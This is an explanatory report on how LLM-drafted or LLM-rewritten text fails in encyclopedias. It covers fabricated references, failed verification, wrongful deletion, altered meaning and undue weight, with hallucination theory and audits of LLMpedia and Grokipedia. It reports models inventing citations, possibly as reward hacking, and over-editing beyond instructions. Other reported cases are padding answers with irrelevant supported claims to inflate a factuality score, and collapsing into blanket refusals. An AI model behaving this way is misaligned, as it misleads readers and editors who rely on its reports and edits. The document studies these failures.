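# AI-suggested text in encyclopedias and other knowledge bases: fabricated facts, wrongful deletion and undue weight

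## What a knowledge base requires of its text, and how an AI suggestion can fail

A knowledge base is a collection of reference entries that readers treat as factual, such as an encyclopedia or a company's product documentation. The people who maintain these collections now use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text to predict what comes next, to draft new entries and to rewrite, shorten, correct or translate old ones. AI-suggested text usually reads well, but it can state things that no source supports, omit accurate and properly sourced material, or give one view of a subject far more room than the literature does.

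Most of the examples come from two encyclopedias. Wikipedia, which began in 2001, is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Its English edition has more than seven million articles, and almost anyone can edit nearly all of them.

The American company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Grok, the company's LLM, writes the entries or adapts them from Wikipedia. Readers can only propose changes, which Grok accepts or declines. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) reported that Grokipedia had 885,279 entries at launch, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia, and that 56% of the entries they collected carried a notice crediting Wikipedia.

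### How editors make and check an entry

A Wikipedia article has no single author and no final version. The site keeps every saved version, so anyone can compare two and restore the older one. Editors discuss disagreements on the article's talk page, where rank counts for little. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, notes that even the co-founder Jimmy Wales has no special editorial privileges. When Wales objected in November 2025 that the article titled "Gaza genocide" was not neutral, one editor replied, "Show your homework and argue your position."

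Arguing of this kind takes up a large share of editors' work. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 40% of Wikipedia edits go to coordination between editors. It also cites the entry on "clean coal technology", which over three years had 39 distinct facts and 142 different rewrites of them. A flat, slightly awkward sentence in a disputed article may therefore be the only wording that all the editors would accept. An LLM that receives only the sentence has none of that history.

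Volunteers cannot open every source behind every edit, so they have to choose which edits to check closely. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), an account of a panel discussion, the Wikipedia editor Sage Ross says they have judged how far to trust a contributor by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Ross is chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which brings students and academics to Wikipedia. AI can produce prose that seems coherent and well informed, so these qualities are no longer a reliable guide. Clumsy or malicious edits have always reached Wikipedia, but they tended to be recognisable from the writing, whereas a fluent AI-written paragraph with tidy footnotes gives a hurried reviewer no reason to check it.

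### The three core content rules

Wikipedia has three core content rules, and editors apply them together.

Verifiability means that a reader must be able to find a claim in a published, reliable source. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, puts the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores the text. That editor must cite a source that "directly supports" the material, meaning that the source states the information explicitly. An editor's certainty that a statement is true does not meet this requirement. Editors may still leave out a well-sourced detail if they agree that it adds nothing to the article.

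The rule also covers removal. Anyone may remove material that lacks a needed citation, but once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, whoever removes the material must name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source, a source that does not contain the claim, or excessive emphasis. Even a worthless citation from an LLM can therefore oblige a reviewer to investigate a sentence they could otherwise have simply removed. Refuting a citation that the model produced in a moment may take a trip to a library. The same provision protects sound text. If an AI rewrite drops a properly sourced sentence and nobody gives a reason, the sentence has been removed without the justification that a human remover would owe.

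The second rule bars original research, meaning facts, allegations or ideas for which no reliable published source exists. Wikipedia's no original research policy extends the ban to synthesis. If one source states A and another states B, an editor may not join them to imply a conclusion C that neither source reaches. In the policy's example, an editor could separately source two facts, that the United Nations aims to maintain peace and that there have been 160 wars since its founding. Joining them with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while writing "and" there have been "only" 160 wars implies that it has succeeded. A model adds small connecting words like these when an editor asks for smoother prose, so a stylistic change can introduce a claim that nobody has published. Editors may still rephrase or translate a source if they keep its meaning.

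The third requirement is a neutral point of view. An article must represent the majority and significant-minority views that reliable sources have published, "in rough proportion to the prominence of each view", as Wikipedia's verifiability policy summarises it. This proportion is called due weight, and a departure from it in either direction is undue weight. A view's prominence depends on how common it is in reliable sources, not on its popularity among editors or the general public. Giving both sides equal room therefore often breaks the rule. An article on the Earth that gave modern flat-Earth belief as much space as geology would mislead even if every sentence had a citation. Length, placement, depth of detail, juxtaposition and pictures can all give undue weight. The rule also covers minor aspects of a subject, so a passing news story should not fill half a biography.

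Weight therefore depends on how the whole article compares with the whole literature, and nobody can judge it from a single sentence. It also depends on which sources an author consulted. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College and has students edit Wikipedia, observed on the Wiki Education panel that chatbots favour free online pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. Text generated from such sources could match their emphasis exactly and still misrepresent the emphasis of the field as a whole.

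### Which jobs put sound text at risk

People give LLMs several different jobs, and what matters for existing text is how much of it passes through the model.

When an AI drafts new text, whether from nothing or from notes and documents, the danger is that it will invent facts. Drafting doesn't put earlier text at risk unless somebody pastes the draft over an existing article. A rewrite of a sound passage has to keep every fact, hedge and citation in the original.

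Copyediting, the correction of grammar, spelling and style, is riskier than it looks. The editor wants a few changes, but a chatbot usually writes out the whole passage again and can change any part of it. Changing more than the instruction asked is called over-editing. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4, an older model, to make only the changes that neutrality required, it also altered grammar and style. The guideline on LLMs that English Wikipedia adopted in March 2026 permits editors to use them for basic copyedits to their own writing. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* quotes the guideline's warning that the meaning may shift until the cited sources no longer support the text.

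A summary leaves things out by design, which matters more when it replaces part of the full text than when it sits beside it. The riskiest place for this is the lead section, the opening paragraphs that many readers never get past. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a spreadsheet of instructions for translators at the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with LLMs. Translators were to copy an article's lead section into Gemini or ChatGPT and adopt suggestions that improved readability without changing the meaning. Translators can't easily judge whether a suggestion changes the meaning without reading the sources behind the lead, and those in a hurry may not read them.

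Translation leaves the original article unchanged but creates a second one, whose claims and citations should each match those in the original. The cited sources support the translation only as far as it is faithful. If it changes a claim, the footnote remains but the source may no longer support the text, and readers of the new article may not know the language they would need to check it.

The remaining job is the suggested change, a proposal for one specific edit, such as a new date or an extra sentence, which someone else accepts or rejects. On Grokipedia, Grok decides. A suggestion that only adds text leaves the existing wording intact but can still upset the article's balance. A suggestion that replaces text puts the old wording at risk, just as a rewrite does.

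### Six kinds of failure

"Hallucination", the usual word for an LLM's errors, means a plausible statement or reference that is false or has no basis. The word is too broad for reviewers, because different errors need different checks, and it doesn't cover anything a model removes. The following division is more useful.

- A false fact is a statement that reliable sources contradict.
- A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist.
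- Failed verification means that the cited work exists but does not contain the claim. 404 Media gives a case from a translated draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France, which cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. The editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found no mention of the family.
- Wrongful deletion is the removal of accurate, properly sourced material. An AI edit can cause it, and so can a human cleanup that strikes out suspected AI text and takes good sentences along.
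- Altered meaning leaves the sentence in place but changes its claim, for instance when "may cause" becomes "causes" or one person's opinion becomes a plain statement.
- Undue weight is a view or detail with more or less room than its prominence in reliable sources warrants.

These categories overlap. A sentence whose meaning has changed will normally fail verification too, and dropping a qualification can create undue weight. The cause still matters because if a rewrite damaged a sound sentence, editors can restore the old wording, but if the claim was never sound, they have to find a source or remove it.

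### Why "unsupported" is different from "false"

A claim is unsupported when the source cited for it does not contain it. An unsupported claim may still be true. If it is well documented elsewhere, it needs a better citation. If it has not been published anywhere, it is original research, which Wikipedia does not allow. The claim may also be false. Sometimes the available evidence is not enough to tell, and a reviewer has to leave the question open.

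Wikipedia's no original research policy makes a related distinction with the sentence "the capital of France is Paris". An article may state this without a citation because suitable sources plainly exist, which makes the claim, in the policy's words, "verifiable, even if not verified". A claim can also be fully supported and still false, as when a newspaper prints the wrong date and an article repeats it with a correct citation. Verifiability gives readers a way to check a claim but doesn't guarantee its truth, though it is arguably all that an encyclopedia written by anonymous strangers can promise.

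The distinction between accuracy and verifiability has become more important as models have improved. Ross said on the Wiki Education panel that today's models can get facts right and point to relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to link a particular statement to the source that supports it. Wunsch reported finding at least one verification failure in every student text that an AI-text detector had flagged. This finding comes from one teacher's courses and covers only flagged text, and a single unsupported sentence is enough for a long passage to fail. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), which draws on the organisation's wider programmes, describes such failures more cautiously as happening "frequently". Neither account gives the share of unsupported claims that were also false. A count of failed verifications therefore does not show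 how much of the text is false, and a high score for factual accuracy is equally poor evidence that a reader could check the text.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented footbridge and two invented sources. Source A, a history of local bridges, gives 1911 as the opening date and describes a flood that carried away the eastern span in March 1932. Eleven engineers testified at the county inquiry. Ten blamed scour, the washing-out of the riverbed around a pier, and the inquiry agreed. The eleventh, R. Pell, blamed flawed iron castings, having found similar flaws in a bridge downstream. Source B, a newspaper report of June 1934, covers the reopening, the end of the old penny toll, and the county surveyor's remark that the wider new span might ease flooding upstream.

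The existing article has this paragraph, with letters for its citations:

> The Lenn footbridge opened in 1911 (A). A flood carried away its eastern span in March 1932, and a county inquiry blamed scour, the washing-out of the riverbed around a pier (A). One of the eleven engineers who testified blamed flawed iron castings instead (A). The bridge reopened in June 1934 without its old penny toll (B). The county surveyor said that the wider new span might ease flooding upstream (B).

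An editor asks a model to improve the flow and receives this:

> The Lenn footbridge opened in 1913 (A) and was the first in the county to have electric light (Marsh, *Iron Crossings*, 1998). A flood carried away its eastern span in March 1932 (A). A county inquiry blamed scour, but the engineer R. Pell blamed flaws in the iron castings, similar to those Pell had found in a bridge downstream (A). The bridge reopened in June 1934 after a public appeal paid for the repairs (B). The wider new span eased flooding upstream (B).

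| In the revision | Failure | What a reviewer must open or compare |
|---|---|---|
| The opening date of 1913 | False fact | Source A, which has 1911 |
| The book by Marsh | Fabricated reference | Library catalogues, which have no such book |
| The public appeal | Failed verification | The whole of source B, which is silent on who paid |
| The missing toll | Wrongful deletion | The old version beside the new, then source B to confirm that the lost fact was sound |
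| "eased flooding" | Altered meaning | The old version beside the new, then source B, where the surveyor says only that it might |
| Pell as the inquiry's equal | Undue weight | Source A's full account of the inquiry, and ideally other histories |

The revision reads better than the original, and nothing in its text reveals the errors. A reviewer who opens every citation will catch the date, the missing book, the public appeal and the flooding, but will miss the removal of the toll, because its citation was deleted with the sentence. Comparing the two versions shows that deletion immediately, but not whether 1913 is an error or a correction. In a real article, a rewrite may change every line, and the comparison then marks so many changes that a reviewer can easily overlook one deleted clause.

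The book by Marsh is harder to dismiss than it looks, because Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids rejecting a source merely because it is costly or difficult to reach, and some legitimate sources exist only in print in a few libraries. A citation to an obscure real book looks the same as a citation to an invented one until somebody searches for the book. Even if the search fails, the claim that the bridge had electric light is only unsupported and may still be true.

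The sentence about Pell would probably survive longest, because everything in it appears in source A and it would pass a claim-by-claim check. It still misleads readers because it drops "one of the eleven", the words that told them how isolated Pell's view was.

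## Theory: why models write unsupported text and lose existing text

An LLM generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, software picks one (usually from among the most likely), and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A sentence about a footbridge and the footnote that follows it are both produced this way. After an opening bracket, the model continues with whatever tends to follow in similar text, such as a surname, a title and a year. The footnote matches the sentence in topic and style because it continues the same text, but next-token prediction includes no step that looks up the source in a catalogue or compares the footnote with the sentence.

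This process can still produce correct references. If a famous paper appears in thousands of bibliographies, training makes its authors' names very likely to follow its title. For an obscure paper, the model has mostly learned what references in that field look like. As evidence of this difference, *GhostCite* (2026) found that the references that recurred across repeated requests were to well-known papers, while invented ones tended to change from run to run. The share of invented references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. A rise is expected because training data stops at some date and recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

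A model can get some parts of a reference right and others wrong. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested several models by asking for references on 50 computer science topics from memory and checking each field. Author names were the least accurate field in every model, probably because a topic suggests a plausible title but not who wrote it. The resulting reference can describe a work that does not exist or, as *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) points out, a real work with the wrong details, which an editor can correct.

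### Why perfect training data would not be enough

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), gives the best-known theoretical account. Most of the group worked at OpenAI. Nature published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It argues that this stage would produce a model that writes some falsehoods even if every training document were true.

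The proof links writing to a yes-or-no test. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and sort them by the model's own probabilities. Any statement whose probability is above 1/|E| counts as valid, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The misclassification rate is the share that this method sorts wrongly. Then:

> error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

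Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the frequency of those statements in the language it is learning.

Both kinds of misclassification lead the model to write false statements. If a false statement is above the threshold, the model by definition writes it with appreciable probability. True statements below the threshold lead to errors less directly. If they are common in the language, a calibrated model must assign a matching amount of probability to statements below the threshold. The true statements there are too few, and each too improbable, to account for all of it, so the rest goes to false ones.

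Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in a name predicts which is correct. If a birthday is missing from the training data, a model can only guess whether a given date is true. Models rarely make spelling errors because spelling has patterns they can learn.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some correction terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million, so the simple rule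 is accurate only for very large training sets. Simulations by Miao and Kearns, cited in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), support the predicted link between novelty in the training data and hallucination.

This account doesn't explain invented references well. Web pages, CVs and other bibliographies mention published works repeatedly, so few should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the Nature version and suggest that the problem is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

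*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers a theory of why storage fails in this way. It considers a system with limited memory that must give a confidence score to any plausible claim, when only a tiny minority of claims are true. Even if the system has been given every true claim, the best use of its memory is to assign high confidence to all of them and to some false ones. Forgetting some true claims, or being mildly unsure about everything, would use the memory less efficiently. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models that they trained on random strings and in larger models that they fine-tuned on data including ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

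### Why later training leaves guesses in place

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This post-training could teach it to write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". Developers select and tune models by such scores.

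Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. To show how ordinary scoring discourages caution, they gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, so the model would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

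*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, which had only pretraining. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. An editor who tells a chatbot to "add sources" may therefore make it more likely to fabricate them.

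Naboulsi does not claim to have proved that rewards cause the fabrication. Naboulsi had predicted an extra rise in fabrication on the questions where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, but it did not appear. Ordinary instruction-following would also explain the main result, since a model trained to do as asked will produce references on request. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

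Rewarding abstention is also harder in practice than in theory. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-ran five training methods meant to improve accuracy. One gives two points for a correct answer, one for declining and minus one for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. In several runs the model collapsed into refusing to answer. When all five methods were applied to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, none significantly outperformed the original on a common benchmark.

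### Assumptions and objections

The pretraining theorem assumes a finite, error-free training set and a calibrated model. The version about one-off facts also assumes that each fact has a single wording and follows no pattern. Real training data contains errors, which should make models err more. The theorem counts a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so it treats a long article with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout. Dividing responses into true and false also suits encyclopedias poorly, because claims that nobody can check may be a more common problem there than false ones. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) found that, in articles GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, Wikipedia contradicted 1.2% of claims and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%.

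*Innovation* (2026) criticizes an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala, which the newer theorem extends. One form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus passes a certain size, and removing that limit requires a further assumption about the probabilities of facts. The paper also distinguishes the claim that a model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim that it must do so at a given rate.

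Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that the transformer, the neural network design behind most LLMs, has to keep producing tokens and cannot detect internally when it lacks knowledge, so better scoring would change how a model words its answers without removing the cause of the false ones. As evidence, they cite their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured database and blocks those that fail, which stopped every false answer in their tests.

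That experiment shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't rule out training. A model can learn when to produce "I don't know", since that is also a string of tokens. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activity gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. They agree that pretrained models will err, and argue only that a finished system need not, since it can abstain. Guo and Li's result is a stronger challenge to their argument, because it implies that with fixed memory, reducing false claims about arbitrary facts means rejecting more true ones.

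Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises the practical objection that frequent admissions of ignorance would spoil the product for users. This objection is weaker for an encyclopedia, whose rules already favor leaving a gap over including an unsupported sentence.

### What retrieval repairs

Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it writes. The model can then copy a title or date from the page instead of reconstructing it from memory, so Guo and Li's memory limit no longer applies. But if the search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues note. The search may also return the wrong passage, perhaps about another person of the same name, and the model then writes a false sentence with a real footnote. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and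 colleagues, 2025) identified retrieval as the main influence on citation quality, whether the model cited sources while writing or afterwards.

A model can still read too much into a passage, even when it has the right one. In the footbridge example, "might ease" became "eased". The shorter wording is a natural continuation, and the prediction step does not compare the strength of the two claims. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model connected to a publication database may also corrupt the bibliographic records while processing the search results.

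Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and describes a pipeline for the model Command R+ that produced an answer without citations, then a version with them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, judged about one in seven citations unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, meaning the model had not used the source it cited. Further training that rewarded correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. An unfaithful citation may still support its sentence, which is all that verifiability requires, but a system that looks for a source afterwards can easily cite a passage that resembles the sentence without fully supporting it.

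Requiring exact quotations removes part of the problem. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 gave a word-for-word quotation from the source for about 98% of their claims, compared with 34% for the older GPT-4.1-mini. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the source, but this doesn't show that they support the claim.

### Why rewriting a whole document is riskier than changing one sentence

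When a chatbot returns a complete revised article, each date, hedge and footnote remains only if the model has reproduced it. In a targeted edit, the model replaces one passage and ordinary software leaves the rest unchanged. The replacement may still be bad, but the damage is limited to a passage that a reviewer knows to check.

Small risks add up over a long text. If an article contains n statements and each survives a rewrite with probability s, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − sⁿ. For 200 statements:

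| Chance that each statement survives | Average number changed | Chance that at least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.2 | about 18% |
| 99% | 2 | about 87% |

Repeated rewriting raises the risk of a change, just as a lower survival rate does. Ten successive rewrites at a survival rate of 99.9% also give a chance of about 87% that at least one statement changes. A targeted edit that regenerates only five statements has a risk of about 5%, even at a survival rate of 99%.

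These figures assume that statements survive or fail independently, which is probably not quite true, because a model may drop a whole paragraph at once. Suppose the 200 statements are grouped in 20 blocks of ten, and each block is kept or lost as a whole, with a 99% chance of being kept. The chance of losing anything then falls from 87% to 18%, but any loss removes at least ten statements, and the average number lost is still two.

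### How frequency turns into weight

Prediction also affects how much space a model gives a view. A model learns from how often words occur together, so a claim on a thousand web pages shapes its output more than a claim in ten scholarly books, even if the pages all copied one another. Neutrality instead requires weighing views by how common they are in reliable sources.

Always picking the most likely wording can exaggerate an imbalance in the training data. Suppose the data makes "flawed castings" 60% likely and "scour" 40% likely after "the bridge failed because of". A system that always picks the most likely continuation will write "flawed castings" every time and leave out the minority view. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding of a similar bias in references, where LLMs favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do.

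Retrieval moves the problem to the search engine, since a view found in four of the five fetched pages will probably dominate the draft. The order of the pages may matter too. In a test with biomedical questions, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) gave models five documents each time, and 81.8% of the time they cited only the first two. This may be partly reasonable if the best documents came first, but the ranking then strongly affects which views readers see.

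### What theory cannot settle about current models

Theory alone cannot establish how often a current model makes any of these errors. The pretraining bound weakens as δ grows, and post-training tends to disturb calibration. If 20% of facts appear once but δ is 0.25, the lower bound on the error rate is negative, so the theorem is consistent with any error rate. Theory also cannot separate the effect of incentives from that of limited memory, since both predict confident falsehoods about obscure facts. The survival rates in the table are assumptions, and only experiments on real edits can measure the actual rates. Kalai and colleagues' theorems also don't cover deletion, because they apply to false statements in what a model writes, and an article that has lost a true sentence may contain no false ones.

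## Claim-by-claim audits of articles written by models

Researchers who audit long model-written texts usually break them into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and check every claim against outside evidence. The results depend heavily on the articles' subjects and the evidence the auditors consult, so two audits of the same model can differ by twenty points or more.

### How an audit works

Saeed and Razniewski used a typical procedure to audit LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that LLMs wrote from memory. Another LLM, the judge, reads an article and extracts up to ten atomic claims. Each claim must name the subject and state a single fact that an encyclopedia could confirm. The judge leaves out opinions and hedged statements.

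A program then collects evidence, using only the subject's name as the search term. If it searched for the claim's own wording, it might favour pages that repeat the same mistake. Finally, the judge compares each claim with the evidence and gives it one of three labels:

- Supported: the evidence states the claim or directly implies it.
- Refuted: the evidence states something incompatible with the claim.
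- Insufficient: the evidence leaves the matter open.

If an article says a school opened in 1920, a source that gives 1850 refutes the claim, but a source that mentions only the school's location neither supports nor refutes it. Judges easily confuse these cases, so Saeed and Razniewski instruct them not to treat missing information as a contradiction.

For N claims, with S supported, R refuted and U insufficient, the measures are:

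- true rate = S / N
- false rate = R / N
- unverifiable rate = U / N
- precision = S / (S + R)

The first three rates add up to 100%. Precision leaves out claims that the evidence does not settle, so it can be much higher than the true rate. If the judge extracts ten claims, finds support for seven, refutes none and cannot settle three, precision is 7/7, or 100%, but the true rate is 70%. LLMpedia's first article, on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, received these rates, so a reader who saw only its precision could assume that every claim was supported.

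Claim-by-claim auditing dates from 2023, when Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which checked biographies against Wikipedia and labelled each claim supported or not supported. SAFE (2024) used Google Search instead. It also rewrote vague references such as "he" and discarded claims that were irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, argues that this relevance check discards too many checkable claims. It has no such check, extracts only verifiable claims and uses three labels.

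### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia has about 1.3 million articles. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about a million of them, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote about 120,000 each. The rest are in smaller sets, mostly for an experiment on political slant. None of the models could use search while writing.

Each of the three large collections started from the article on Bush. The model proposed six or seven section headings, wrote the text and marked links to other subjects, which became the next articles. GPT-5-mini produced 70 million links, and about 1.06 million subjects remained after software removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer". The design let the models choose the subjects because an ordinary test covers only what its authors thought to ask. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each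 collection, only 7.3% appeared in all three.

They used two tiers of evidence: the Wikipedia article on the subject, and up to three web pages. The web pages came mainly from a list of 133 domains that included Britannica, government sites, academic publishers and news organisations, but not Wikipedia or its copies. The main results come from a random sample of 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini.

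| Subjects | Evidence | Articles with usable evidence | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 | Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| The same 1,000 | Web | 779 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| The 433 that Wikipedia lacks | Web | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Each rate is averaged across articles, so an article with two claims counts as much as one with ten. The last row leaves out 122 subjects for which the search found no usable page. If their claims counted as unverifiable, the true rate for subjects missing from Wikipedia would be about 41%.

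Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The comparison is loose because every MMLU question has an answer key, while a true claim earns no credit in the audit if Wikipedia omits it.

### What the low false rate means

The false rate of 1.2% is best read as a minimum, because a claim counts as false only if the evidence contradicts it, and a three-paragraph Wikipedia article about a minor official contains too few facts to contradict many claims. If the judge's labels are correct, the real share of false claims could be anywhere from 1.2% to nearly 32%, the upper figure being the share if every unverifiable claim were also false.

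The share of unverifiable claims rose with distance from the starting article. Among subjects one link away from Bush, 94.0% of claims were true and 4.0% unverifiable. Six links away, 56.0% were true and 43.0% unverifiable, but the false rate never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's claims about obscure subjects are not more often false, and that the available evidence does not cover the model's knowledge of them. In a companion paper about the project's website, they more cautiously describe the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination".

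The cautious reading is safer, because invented details about an obscure person would produce the same pattern. The theory of one-off facts also predicts more invention where training data is thin. Tests with answer keys give some idea of how large the problem could be. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of short and deliberately hard factual questions, the closely related model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The 26% does not carry over to articles, because the questions are chosen to be hard and a model writing an article can leave out details it lacks. However, the result shows that a model of this kind can make many errors when every answer is checkable.

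The other two models followed the same pattern. On subjects common to all three collections, the true rates were 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek and 79.1% for Llama. On other subjects, the rates fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%, but precision fell by at most 1.1 points.

The judge was a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, so a human expert rechecked 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each label. The expert agreed with 88% of the supported verdicts, 82% of the refuted and 94% of the insufficient. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, since the expert counted 37 supported claims and the judge 33. That is true of a sample with equal numbers of each label, but most claims in the actual articles are supported, so mistakes in that group matter most. Applying the expert's corrections to the actual mix would lower the true rate from 68% to about 62%, but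 this estimate depends mainly on four disputed claims.

A smaller check covered 30 verdicts on web evidence, ten for each label. Its published results cannot all be right, because they include 93.3% agreement on supported claims, and the agreement rate for ten claims must be a multiple of 10%.

### Why a smaller test gave much higher figures

Saeed and Razniewski also tried eight settings for GPT-5-mini. They generated 5,000 articles with each and audited 500. The setting they chose for the full encyclopedia scored 89.5% true, 4.5% false and 6.0% unverifiable. Its true score was 21 points higher than in the random sample, which used the same model and setting. The best setting reached 93.7% true.

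The prominence of the subjects probably explains most of the gap. In the full run, only about 2,400 subjects were within two links of Bush. A collection of 5,000 articles would therefore have stopped about three links out, among fairly well-known subjects, whereas most of the million articles were at least four links away. The full run's true rates were 84.6% at two links and 80.3% at three, so a mixture would score about 82%. That accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference, but not for the higher false rate, since the full run had only 1.1% false claims at two links and 0.6% at three.

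In this test, having the model write a fact sheet before the article cut unverifiable claims from 6.0% to 3.4% but cost about a third more. Letting it reason for longer raised the rate of false claims from 4.5% to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to speculative detail. Both results come from one small model, and larger models may respond differently.

### The comparison with Grokipedia

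GPT-5-mini also wrote articles on 1,000 subjects that Grokipedia covers and that are among the most edited on Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski downloaded Grokipedia's entries on 24 February 2026 and extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia and GPT-5-mini article.

| Articles and evidence | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, checked against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
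| Grokipedia, checked against Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, checked against the web | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Grokipedia, checked against the web | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

Grokipedia scored lower even though its wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. Its entries averaged 0.49 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared vocabulary, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5-mini's. Saeed and Razniewski call this the retrieval trap, meaning that text can resemble a reliable source without being as reliable.

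Length complicates the comparison. Grokipedia's entries averaged 7,376 words, against 2,016 for GPT-5-mini and 4,105 for the Wikipedia articles. They must have contained much that Wikipedia does not cover, whether true or false, and ten claims are a much smaller part of each entry. The gap in the true rate shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9 with web evidence, which suggests that Wikipedia's omissions explained some of it. Length alone is a weaker explanation for the false rate, which was more than twice as high for Grokipedia with either kind of evidence. However, that difference is only about one claim in a hundred, and the human expert trusted the judge's "refuted" labels least.

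### How padding and silence raise a score

Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods in October 2026 and found that they largely failed to make a small model more factual. They also examined the scoring. They used VeriScore and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence did not settle it, so their "precision" is the same as the true rate above.

VeriScore counts supported claims whether or not they answer the question. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. The web supports such statements, so the response earned a factuality score of 0.93 in training. That score was calculated as S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total, so a response with thirteen claims, all supported, would score 0.93. Asked about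 a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

VeriScore also gave credit for repetition and empty statements. It twice extracted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader from a biography of her, and counted both instances. From a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles and labelled them supported.

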